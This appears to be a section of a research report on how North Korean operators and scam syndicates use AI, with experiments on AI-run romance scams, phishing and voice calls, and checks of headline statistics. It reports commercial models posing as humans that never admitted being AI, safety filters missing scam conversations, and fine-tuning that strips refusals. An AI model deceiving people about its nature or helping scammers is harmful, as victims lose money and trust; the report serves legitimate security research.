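In August 2025, Anthropic described a large number of accounts that North Korean remote workers had used to get and keep technology jobs. About 61% of their activity was front-end development (building the parts of a website that users see), 26% was scripting and general programming, 10% was preparing for interviews, and 3% was work on servers. Anthropic judged that about 80% of the use was consistent with already having a job.

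The company concluded that these workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. It published simulated examples of their requests. In one, a worker asks how to check whether a programming language is installed. In another, a worker asks what a smiley face means.

"Complete dependency" is Anthropic's inference, because logs record what the workers asked for, not what they could have done alone. At least some of them probably did lack the skills they were paid for, since a competent engineer with three jobs might hand easy work to Claude but would hardly need help with basic tools. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and tips from other companies, so it may have missed more careful or more skilled workers.

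These workers were on rung one of the capability ladder (using a chatbot), whatever their skill as programmers. They would have had an obvious reason to use a North Korean coding model, because a worker who can't do the job without Claude may lose the salary when Anthropic closes the account. Their reliance on an American company suggests they had nothing comparable from home in 2025. Today they could switch to an open-weight model.

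Another North Korean group continued its attacks without Claude. In October 2024, members of the "Contagious Interview" campaign, who pose as recruiters and hide malware in coding tests, opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic banned two before anyone had typed a prompt, and the group abandoned the others. It went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims.

### Photographs, voices and interviews

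The remote workers also use AI to alter their photographs. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, published in June 2025, describes workers replacing the pictures in stolen identity documents and making their own portraits look more professional. The Record reports that in October 2024 Microsoft had found a public collection of the workers' files, which included real and AI-enhanced photographs, résumés and email accounts. ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?* names one of the tools, an app called Face Swap, and says that workers use voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews.

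A worker who puts his own face on a stolen document doesn't need to swap his face on a video call, because his real face matches the document. Unit 42 studied one group's fake résumés and concluded, with moderate confidence, that the slightly different headshots showed a real member, who probably had to appear on video calls. Editing a photograph with an app takes about as much skill as using a chatbot.

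American criminal cases show that an even simpler way to pass an interview is to have a real American attend it. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland got software jobs in his own name and let someone in China do the work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he attended a video interview himself and held up his driving licence and passport. Accomplices can also help with checks that face-swapping software cannot get around. Two men who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025 had taken employers' drug tests in the workers' place.

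The largest of these cases involved Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. She received eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

These convictions are strong evidence of how the helpers worked, but they don't establish whether other workers used live face-swapping. The defendants were Americans who lent their names, homes and faces, while the workers who might have altered a photograph or video were abroad.

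### What the hackers ask chatbots to do

North Korea's hackers are better programmers than the remote workers in Anthropic's records, but they use chatbots for similar tasks. In November 2025, Google reported that the North Korean group UNC1069 had asked Gemini about cryptocurrency and where wallet programs store their data. The group also used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings, and tried to get it to produce code for stealing cryptocurrency. Another group, UNC4899, used Gemini to write code and research how to exploit software flaws.

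A third group, UNC2970, impersonates corporate recruiters and mainly targets the defence industry. Google reported in February 2026 that the group had used Gemini to look up technical jobs and their salaries. Google had not by then seen any government-backed group gain a breakthrough capability from AI.

Three months later, Google reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test programs that exploit them. Google thinks the group could not practically have done this much work without AI. If APT45 wrote software to send the prompts, it was on rung two, building software on someone else's model. Google doesn't say whether the results helped the group steal money.

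BlueNoroff shows much more in-house skill in its malware than in its use of AI. Kaspersky's *Crypto wasted* describes at least seven chains of programs for infecting a victim's computer, written in languages including Go, Rust, Swift and Nim. Kaspersky believes generative AI sped up this work. That is plausible, since coding assistants make it easier to work in an unfamiliar language, but it would still be rung one. The malware also collects victims' OpenAI keys, along with many other credentials.

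### The deepfake meetings

North Korean hackers reportedly use deepfakes of executives in video meetings. The claim became widely known in June 2025 through The Hacker News' *Deepfake Zoom Scam* (2025), which describes an investigation by the security company Huntress. An employee of a cryptocurrency foundation joined what looked like a Zoom call with the foundation's leaders, and the people on the call got the employee to install malware. Security Boulevard's *N. Korean Group BlueNoroff Uses Deepfake Zoom Calls in Crypto Scams* (2025) adds a second case, at a Canadian online gambling company.

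In October 2025, Kaspersky published a different explanation after investigating a BlueNoroff campaign it calls GhostCall. The hackers pose as investors and invite executives to a meeting. The link leads to a web page that imitates Zoom. The page asks for access to the camera, as a real meeting would, and secretly sends the picture to the hackers. The victim sees three other participants and, a few seconds later, a prompt to install a Zoom update that is actually malware.

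Kaspersky found that the other participants in the video calls were earlier victims, whose cameras the hackers had recorded in the same way. Many victims thought these participants were deepfakes. The calls required web programming and stolen video, but no machine learning.

Kaspersky lists Huntress among the companies that had already described GhostCall, so the people in the original "deepfake" case may have been real too. But the employee recognised the leaders of their own organisation, so the hackers would have needed footage of those particular people.

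Investigators later found some AI-generated material. Arctic Wolf copied more than 950 files from a BlueNoroff server in 2026 and linked them to 100 targets. It found real video of 36 of the targets and eight images made with ChatGPT, seven of which were portraits labeled with real people's names. The attribution to ChatGPT is very reliable because OpenAI puts a digitally signed record of origin in the images it generates. Arctic Wolf found no sign of any other image generator.

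Arctic Wolf also concluded that the hackers had used Adobe Premiere Pro, an ordinary video editor, to combine these portraits with recordings of someone nodding and gesturing. This is less certain, because the company reconstructed the method from file names and information that editing software leaves in a file. It also gives the number of videos linked to the main editing project as 73 in some places and 117 in another. Making a still portrait blink and turn convincingly would normally require face-swapping or animation software as well. Arctic Wolf reports no trace of such software, but converting a video often erases the record of how it was made. If the hackers ran a free face-swapping model themselves, they were on rung three.

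Victims' accounts can't establish whether the attackers used AI. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a victim who reported seeing what appeared to be a deepfake of another company's chief executive. Inman and Hernandez, who work for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, examined the victim's computer but recovered nothing that could show whether AI had been involved. Google had reported three months earlier that UNC1069 used deepfake videos, but did not explain how it knew they were fake.

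In July 2026 the security company JUMPSEC obtained the source code of the fake meeting pages, which the hackers had left exposed on their servers. The code shows that the "live" participant is a prepared video. It has no sound, and the operator types messages blaming a faulty microphone. The malicious prompt appears less than 14 seconds after the operator joins. JUMPSEC also says that the faces came from ChatGPT, but the code of a web page can't show how someone made a video, so this is weak support for Arctic Wolf's account.

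A silent 14-second video is much easier to fake than the live calls that scam compounds make. BlueNoroff avoids the difficult parts of a deepfake by pretending the call is broken. The supposed fault also gives the victim a reason to install the "update".

The only machine learning JUMPSEC describes in the code itself is a background-blur feature from Google's free MediaPipe library. The blur makes the fake Microsoft Teams page look more like the real one. Running this small downloaded model puts the developers on rung three by the strict definition, but it is very little evidence of how skilled they are.

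### What North Korea's own researchers can do

Some North Korean machine-learning researchers publish their work. Hyuk Kim surveyed it in January 2024 for 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, and found research on recognising whether people were wearing masks properly, keeping nuclear reactors safe and simulating battles. Some of the researchers had worked with scholars abroad, including in China.

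These papers are fairly good evidence that North Koreans can train their own models (rung five), at least small ones. Other specialists can judge whether the methods make sense, though they usually can't rerun the programs. But the papers don't show that BlueNoroff can train models, because a university researcher who trains one to recognise masks may never have met anyone from the group.

Research Center 227 would be a more direct link between research and hacking. In March 2025, Daily NK, a news site in Seoul, reported that the Reconnaissance General Bureau was setting up this centre to develop hacking technology with AI, and would staff it with about 90 specialists. If so, the agency behind BlueNoroff has its own AI researchers. But Daily NK relies on anonymous informants inside North Korea, and outsiders can't check what they say. No publicly known model or attack has come from the centre.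 Even if the report is right about the centre's purpose, its staff may not train models, since "AI-based hacking" could mean using Gemini as APT45 did.

The evidence on computing power is weaker still. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* says that a 2025 defence pact with Russia made it possible for North Korea to get high-end computing resources. This is a security company's assertion, and it doesn't show that any chips arrived. The date is also odd, because the two countries signed their best-known defence treaty in June 2024.

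United Nations sanctions forbid the sale of computers and chips to North Korea, which probably makes it much harder for the country to train a leading model. Money would be less of an obstacle, since the Bybit theft alone would have covered the cost. But sanctions can't explain an absence of fine-tuned models, because a country that gets its workers hired under false names could presumably rent a graphics processor the same way.

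### What state backing adds

The evidence about North Korea's fraudsters is stronger than the evidence about its state researchers, and it indicates that the fraudsters are less capable at machine learning.

| Evidence | Kind of proof | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records of remote workers | Logs, as summarised by the company | Rung one |
| Google's records of APT45 | Logs, as summarised by the company | Rung two, if the group automated its prompts |
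| Files that Arctic Wolf copied from BlueNoroff | The hackers' own files | Rung one, or three if they ran a face-swapping model |
| Convictions of American helpers | Proof in court | No machine learning |
| Published North Korean research | Scientific papers | Rung five, for the researchers only |
| Reports of Research Center 227 | Anonymous informants | No particular rung |
| Russian help with computing | A security company's assertion | No particular rung |

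State backing lets these operations wait longer for money than most criminals can. In the attack that led Arctic Wolf to the server, the hackers arranged a meeting about five months in advance, and after breaking in they kept their access for 66 days. North Korea can also spend years training people. According to Anthropic, its remote workers traditionally studied at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University. But Anthropic's records suggest that the state now sends out people with much less training.

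The North Korean state also provides its hacking groups with staff. The times recorded in BlueNoroff's files cluster in Korean office hours, Monday to Friday, and the group maintains malware for Windows, macOS and Linux. Inman and Hernandez found unused settings in one of UNC1069's programs and inferred from them that some of its developers were less proficient than other North Korean hackers.

A state can protect its employees from arrest, though not its helpers abroad. Yang lost his CAPTCHA-solving platform in China when the police came, but a BlueNoroff developer in Pyongyang can keep improving the same software for years, even after foreign investigators have published its code.

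These advantages would all help North Korea build models, and unlike most gangs, it can wait for results. But nobody has publicly shown that its fraud operators use a model that North Koreans trained or fine-tuned. The operators' own files show them getting portraits from ChatGPT, which anyone could do.

Investigators could easily have missed a home-made model running in Pyongyang. The BlueNoroff files cover only one part of North Korea's operations, and the operator's recorded activity ends in January 2026. North Korea may well have fine-tuned a model to sort stolen data or find software flaws. But it has had little need for one in its fake meetings, because it gets the video from its victims.

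## Experiments on what a small group could do

Experiments can show what a few people with ordinary equipment are able to build, even when outsiders can't inspect a criminal group's own computers, such as those in Pyongyang. Research teams have run scam-like conversations, sent phishing emails to thousands of people and deliberately made open-weight models more dangerous. A successful experiment shows what is possible with the team's skills, money and models, but not whether criminals do it. A failed experiment is weaker evidence, because another team might succeed or a later model might make the task easy.

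### Romance scams and the people who run them

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, their name for pig-butchering, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers, many of them trafficking survivors, but 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

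The scam has three stages. Workers send opening messages to large numbers of people, then spend weeks building trust with those who reply. Senior staff take over to get the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, mostly by following scripts. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, which data from one division can't support. Scripted text conversation is the kind of work a language model could do.

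From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI. All of them said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. Short video calls with face-swapping were also routine. Fewer than 35% described experiments with automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a model that handled the whole trust-building stage on its own.

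These interviews are the best evidence so far that some syndicates employ AI staff. Gressel and colleagues report software teams that automate the first contact and build deepfake and translation tools. These syndicates have in-house capability, but probably on rung two of the capability ladder. The one AI specialist quoted describes using language models to write replies, not training them, and a "translation system" may be little more than a connection to ChatGPT.

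Managers also told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. The managers presumably meant chatbots that other companies run, since a model on the syndicate's own server wouldn't send data to anyone else.

### A week with two strangers

The researchers then tested whether a model could build trust over several days. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers thought both were people. Twenty-two of the 32 volunteers who started the study finished it.

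The agent used two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The team wrote its own software to help the agent remember earlier conversations and write text messages like a person, which makes this rung-two work.

At the end of the week, the volunteers rated how much they trusted each partner, and the AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about seven of every 1,000 studies. The AI scored particularly well on emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but its small lead on reliability could have been due to chance.

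Each partner also asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). This result is less convincing than the one on trust because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app.

The comparison favoured the AI in other ways. Its human rivals were university employees with six hours of training, while a real scammer may have months of practice. Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, which may partly explain why they trusted it more. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, and nobody asked them for money. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many strangers would answer a first message or hand over their savings.

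When the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one partner had been an AI, 20 identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since volunteers who became suspicious during the week mostly accepted the AI's excuses. But the result may also mean that people can tell the difference fairly well when they have a reason to compare, which victims seldom have.

The safeguards tested did not stop the deception. The team asked three commercial models, which had been instructed to pose as a person, five questions, such as whether they were bots. In 300 attempts, no reply disclosed that it came from an AI. The team also tested three content filters on 250 generated romance-scam conversations, and none of the filters detected any. One filter caught 97.6% of generated tax scams. Those contain threats and demands, whereas the early stages of a romance scam look like friendship.

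The experiment predicted later events well. By April 2026, the dating-app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 was using Claude to run thousands of AI personas.

### Phishing emails for three cents

Researchers were testing machine-written phishing well before ChatGPT. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an early tool by Seymour and Tully that picked promising targets on social media and wrote to them about their interests. Between 30% and 66% of the targets clicked.

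*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails on 112 people. GPT-4's emails got 30% to 44% of recipients to click, while emails that people wrote by hand using a set of persuasion techniques got 69% to 79%. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully automated emails and emails by human experts both got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for a control group. But this trial had only 101 participants in four groups.

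Older people clicked much less often in another trial. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. Click rates depend so heavily on the recipients and the setting that only comparisons within the same trial are very informative.

The newest trial is also far larger. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email based on the summary.

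| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent there and by emails delivered in the other rows. It says personalisation almost tripled the click rate, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, puts the increase at 2.4 times.

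Both figures probably exaggerate the effect of personalisation. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, but most people who got a generic one had none. The team also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had public information online, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Among comparable people, then, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

Each generated email still cost less than three cents, or about 29 cents per click, and took about 45 seconds on one graphics processor. The researcher who wrote emails by hand spent seven minutes on each, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The handwritten emails were much more persuasive, but one person working at that pace could not have written to thousands of people.

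The experiment measured clicks rather than stolen passwords, and the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. The filter setting probably made little difference, because when the team ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's security systems, the systems flagged only one.

Czybik and colleagues assumed that their attacker wanted secrecy and would therefore run open-weight models on private hardware, which is rung three. The small models they tried often wrote badly structured emails, so they fine-tuned one with LoRA, which is rung four. In a small side test, however, ChatGPT profiled the targets better than the local models did. A criminal with a ChatGPT account could therefore probably skip the fine-tuning and get better emails, at the risk that OpenAI would notice.

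### Automated scam calls

A phone scammer can normally talk to only one victim at a time. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI voices could remove that limit. The researchers gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. For a cloned voice of a sister in distress, the figure was 36%.

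These results are survey answers, so they don't show whether people would have paid. People may be more careful with a stranger's recorded call than with a live one that seems to come from their own sister, or they may be less careful in a survey because no money is at stake.

The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, also estimates that profits would be low. A human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the AI systems would make between $1 and $3 an hour, and the others would lose money. Building the software would take about $16,120 of an engineer's time, so even the most profitable system would have to make calls 24 hours a day for 226 days to recover the cost. A supplier could spread that cost over many customers, which is another reason for a fraudster to buy the software rather than build it.

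### Recognising fake voices and faces

Listeners in the voice experiment identified about 70% of the AI callers as AI, but recognised only 24% to 46% of the human callers as human. People who suspect almost every caller would produce this pattern, and they would be little better protected if they also had to answer calls from their real relatives.

People seem to be growing more suspicious of genuine voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares its results with those of a 2021 study. Accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) finds that in studies of fake voices and videos, people often do little better than chance.

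Most voice tests use short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out. On a real call, a victim hears a story and can ask questions, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The tests therefore don't show how well people would detect an AI voice on a real call.

Software does better in the laboratory. In *SENTRY*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on speech passed through a simulated phone line, and it classified 94.75% of the samples correctly. However, the fakes came from a 2019 collection, and the detector had trained on voices from the same six systems that made them. The researchers haven't yet tested it on voices from other systems.

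Even at that accuracy, with an error rate of about 5% for both genuine and fake voices, a detector on a phone network where one call in 1,000 was fake would flag more than 50 genuine callers for each fake it caught. Results on real recordings may be much worse. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which detectors' error rates rose by as much as ten times on audio from outside the laboratory. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) suggests this is because the voice in a real fraud may pass through a loudspeaker as well as the phone network, steps that most research datasets leave out.

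There is less evidence on live face-swapping. The picture sometimes warped when 404 Media tried Haotian, but one reporter's trial can't show how often victims would notice.

### Making an open-weight model dangerous

Experiments on fine-tuning distinguish a model that doesn't refuse from one that is better at crime, and a gang might want either. Removing refusals is easy and cheap. By 2023, researchers had shown that further training could undo a model's safety training.

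Adding skill is much harder, at least for hacking. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. That attacker would be a very capable rung-four group, far more capable than any gang in the public record.

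Researchers reduced a model's refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose so little that the improvement could have been chance. The score remained below that of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. In simulated computer networks, neither model completed an attack without hints.

The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. More hacking practice didn't fix this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

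OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, and the researchers acknowledge that their training set was small. But they had better training software than a criminal is likely to have. Their result suggests that in 2025 a gang could have spent a million dollars on fine-tuning and gained very little hacking skill.

A small group would have done better to wait for newer open models. In 2026, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It was far behind the best closed models, though. On 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results.

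Moonshot's next model was so much better that the company took steps to limit it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, so removing it doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

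But Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3%, so the new model still gave criminals who downloaded it far more hacking skill. One developer's restraint also makes less difference when criminals can choose a similar model from a rival that didn't show the same restraint, such as DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, about 25 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Few gangs could run it on their own hardware, so most would have to rent access, which would put them on rung two.

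### Why criminals do less than they could

Experiments have reached higher rungs than the criminals whose tools investigators have been able to examine, but the gap varies from task to task.

| Task | Shown in an experiment | Seen in criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust by text | An agent on commercial models, rung two | AI personas on dating apps, rung two |
| Writing phishing emails | Local models, one of them fine-tuned, rung four | Messages written with chatbots, rung one |
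| Making scam calls | Open models on home hardware, rung three | A kit that uses commercial services, rung two |
| Hacking | A fine-tuned model with little extra skill, rung four | Commercial coding agents, rungs one and two |

Working substitutes explain much of the difference. The 34 insiders all had ChatGPT, and it did what they needed. Refusals were hardly a problem for the hacker in Addis Ababa either. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker could have removed an open model's refusals instead, but would have gained very little.

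For long conversations, criminal groups may use people instead of AI. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for API use. Heiding has written that AI is more cost-efficient than human scammers, even those in lower-income countries, but he was referring to email phishing. Both claims could be true, because a phishing attack may need only one message, while a romance scam takes weeks of them. The cost comparison the insiders described will change if models get cheaper or police raids make it harder to hold workers captive.

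A lack of skilled staff is a good explanation for lone fraudsters, who may not have the expertise or computing power that open models require. It is a weaker explanation for the syndicates, because some of them had AI specialists by November 2024. The syndicates could presumably have hired someone to fine-tune a model if they had expected it to make money.

There is also a delay between experiments and criminal use, and scam calls give a rough measure of it. Smith (2024), an analyst at the security company CyberCX, described an automated voice-phishing system that ran entirely on open models and consumer hardware. Later that year, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) described one that used commercial services. In September 2026, KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reported that the security company Group-IB had found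 a criminal kit that could hold the whole conversation with a victim.

That is a gap of about two years, although the kit may have existed for some time before Group-IB found it. Smith had already shown that open models could work, so the kit's makers probably chose four commercial AI services for convenience.

Some criminal use may also have gone unnoticed. The interviews included people who are missing from forum studies and company records, but most were low-level workers, and the interviews ended in 2025. A fine-tuned model could most easily escape notice in phishing. A gang that copied Czybik and colleagues' approach would not appear in AI companies' records, and neither a spam filter nor an investigator could easily tell that a fine-tuned model had written the gang's emails.

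## Headline figures and claims checked against their sources

A fine-tuned model may leave no trace, so any statistic about AI crime depends heavily on what people chose to count. The original sources for several well-known figures and cases support much smaller claims than those in the headlines.

### The 80% ransomware figure

The working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that gangs using AI had carried out 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks (2,272 of 2,811). Two of its four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

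The team labeled eight gangs as users of AI and counted all of their attacks, without looking for AI in each one. By this method, if one member of the gang LockBit had asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would count as using AI.

The evidence for the labels was thin. For four gangs, which carried out three quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites general overviews from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. For the gang Akira, it cites a web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025. Judging by the titles, only the source on the gang FunkSec is about criminals already using AI. FunkSec carried out 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

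The total of 2,811 attacks is also a problem, because it exactly matches the combined 2024 attacks of the ten leading "AI associated" ransomware gangs listed in another of the paper's tables. The 80.83% is therefore almost certainly eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten gangs the team had picked, with every other gang left out. The remaining two, Play and Medusa, are also on the "AI associated" list, so counting every gang on that list would have given 100%.

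Siegel and colleagues wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by more than 1,000% since 2022. The title of the press release they cite refers to a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since ChatGPT's launch, not in AI-generated ones.

Sivesind told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025) that AI had powered the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Later that year the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the MIT Sloan paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and, Techzine reports, announced a revised version.

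The percentage is useless as evidence. Even a sound figure for "AI-enabled" gangs would be weak evidence of in-house capability, because a gang that uses ChatGPT is only on rung one of the capability ladder.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. PromptLock was the New York University (NYU) demonstration program that uses a language model to write new code while it runs. ESET's press release called it a proof of concept in the text but not in the headline.

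According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the NYU team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, Google's public site for checking suspicious files. ESET found a real program there that could steal and encrypt data. But a sample on VirusTotal doesn't show who wrote it or whether anyone has used it in an attack.

After hearing from the researchers, ESET added a note on 3 September maintaining that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible only if "case" means a program rather than a crime. NYU's engineering school, Tandon, says in *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* that the prototype won't work outside a laboratory.

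PromptLock is therefore evidence that university researchers could build such a program around a freely available model, which is rung-three work, but not that any criminal had done so.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, attended a video meeting with someone who seemed to be the company's chief financial officer. He then sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

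Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent of the Hong Kong police, told reporters that the fraudsters in this case had made the videos beforehand from public footage, and that there was no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press (2024)). But people often retell it as a conversation with live deepfakes. The introduction to the World Economic Forum's interview with Arup's information chief, Rob Greig, *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), says the employee talked to them.

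The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes how the fraud unfolded. A phishing email purporting to be from the finance chief invited the employee to a meeting about confidential transactions. At the meeting, the employee received instructions from a recording. The fraudster then ended the meeting on a pretext, and the employee received further payment instructions by instant message.

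Some details are still unclear. Chan said that everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake, but The Standard reports that, according to police, the fraudsters had told other employees to attend as well. It also mentions one-to-one video calls, but the police haven't said whether those were live.

A recorded deepfake is much easier to make than a live one. The software doesn't have to produce each frame within 33 milliseconds, and the fraudster can throw away bad takes. After the fraud, Greig tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took him about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result very convincing.

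If the Arup fraudsters made the recording by running downloaded software, they would be on rung three. Using an online service would have taken less skill. Nobody has publicly identified the software or the fraudsters, and the investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

The Arup case is also weak evidence that criminals could not fake live video at the time. Haotian AI's wallets had been receiving money since October 2023. The Arup fraudsters may not have needed a live call, since an employee who thinks the finance chief is in a hurry may not expect a chance to ask questions.

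### Whether AI makes scams more profitable

Chainalysis, the cryptocurrency-tracing company, is the source of the best-known figure on AI's value to scammers. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that scams with visible payments to AI suppliers took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without them. The scams with such payments also received about nine times as many transfers a day.

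Burns Koven, who works for Chainalysis, interpreted the extra transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once. That may be true, but larger gangs buy more of everything, including AI, so their size could also explain the transfers. A hypothetical example in which AI has no effect produces nearly the same ratio.

Suppose there are 100 gangs. Ten are large and steal $5 million each, and 90 are small and steal $500,000 each. Six of the large gangs and four of the small ones buy face-swapping software, but it has no effect on how much they steal.

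| | Large gangs | Small gangs | Total stolen | Average per gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the software | 6 | 4 | $32 million | $3.2 million |
| Didn't buy it | 4 | 86 | $63 million | $0.7 million |

Gangs that bought the software earn about 4.6 times as much on average as those that didn't, because most of the buyers were already large. To find out whether the software helps, an analyst would have to compare gangs of similar size, or the same gang before and after the purchase.

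Other figures in the testimony suggest that a gang's size matters a great deal. By a similar comparison, scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A gang with hundreds of workers probably takes in more money and also needs more accounts, which is a more plausible explanation for the second figure than fake accounts multiplying a gang's income by 238.

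The comparison could also understate any benefit from AI. A gang that uses free software or pays for ChatGPT with a credit card has no visible payment to an AI supplier, so it is counted in the group "without" AI. We can't tell which error is larger.

Chainalysis compared different operations, but The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* presented the comparison as cause and effect, describing "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

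The payments are better evidence of where scammers get their technology. The gangs bought face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models from Chinese-language suppliers, many of them on Telegram, as we would expect if they had little in-house capability.

### AI in the FBI's complaint figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, of which 22,364 (2.2%) were AI-related. The AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. The FBI began counting these complaints in 2025, so there are no comparable earlier figures to show a trend.

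A complaint is AI-related if the information in it refers to AI, whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used it. A complaint about a bogus "AI trading" scheme could count even if a person wrote every message. Victims can also wrongly suspect AI, as people did when North Korea's GhostCall hackers showed them recordings of real people. The number of such complaints, like a count of forum posts, therefore partly measures how much people talk about AI.

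The definition also misses many AI-assisted crimes, because victims often can't tell that AI was used. Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints referred to AI. A ransomware victim sees locked files and a ransom note, but can't see whether a chatbot helped write the program. The $893 million figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses to AI-assisted crime.

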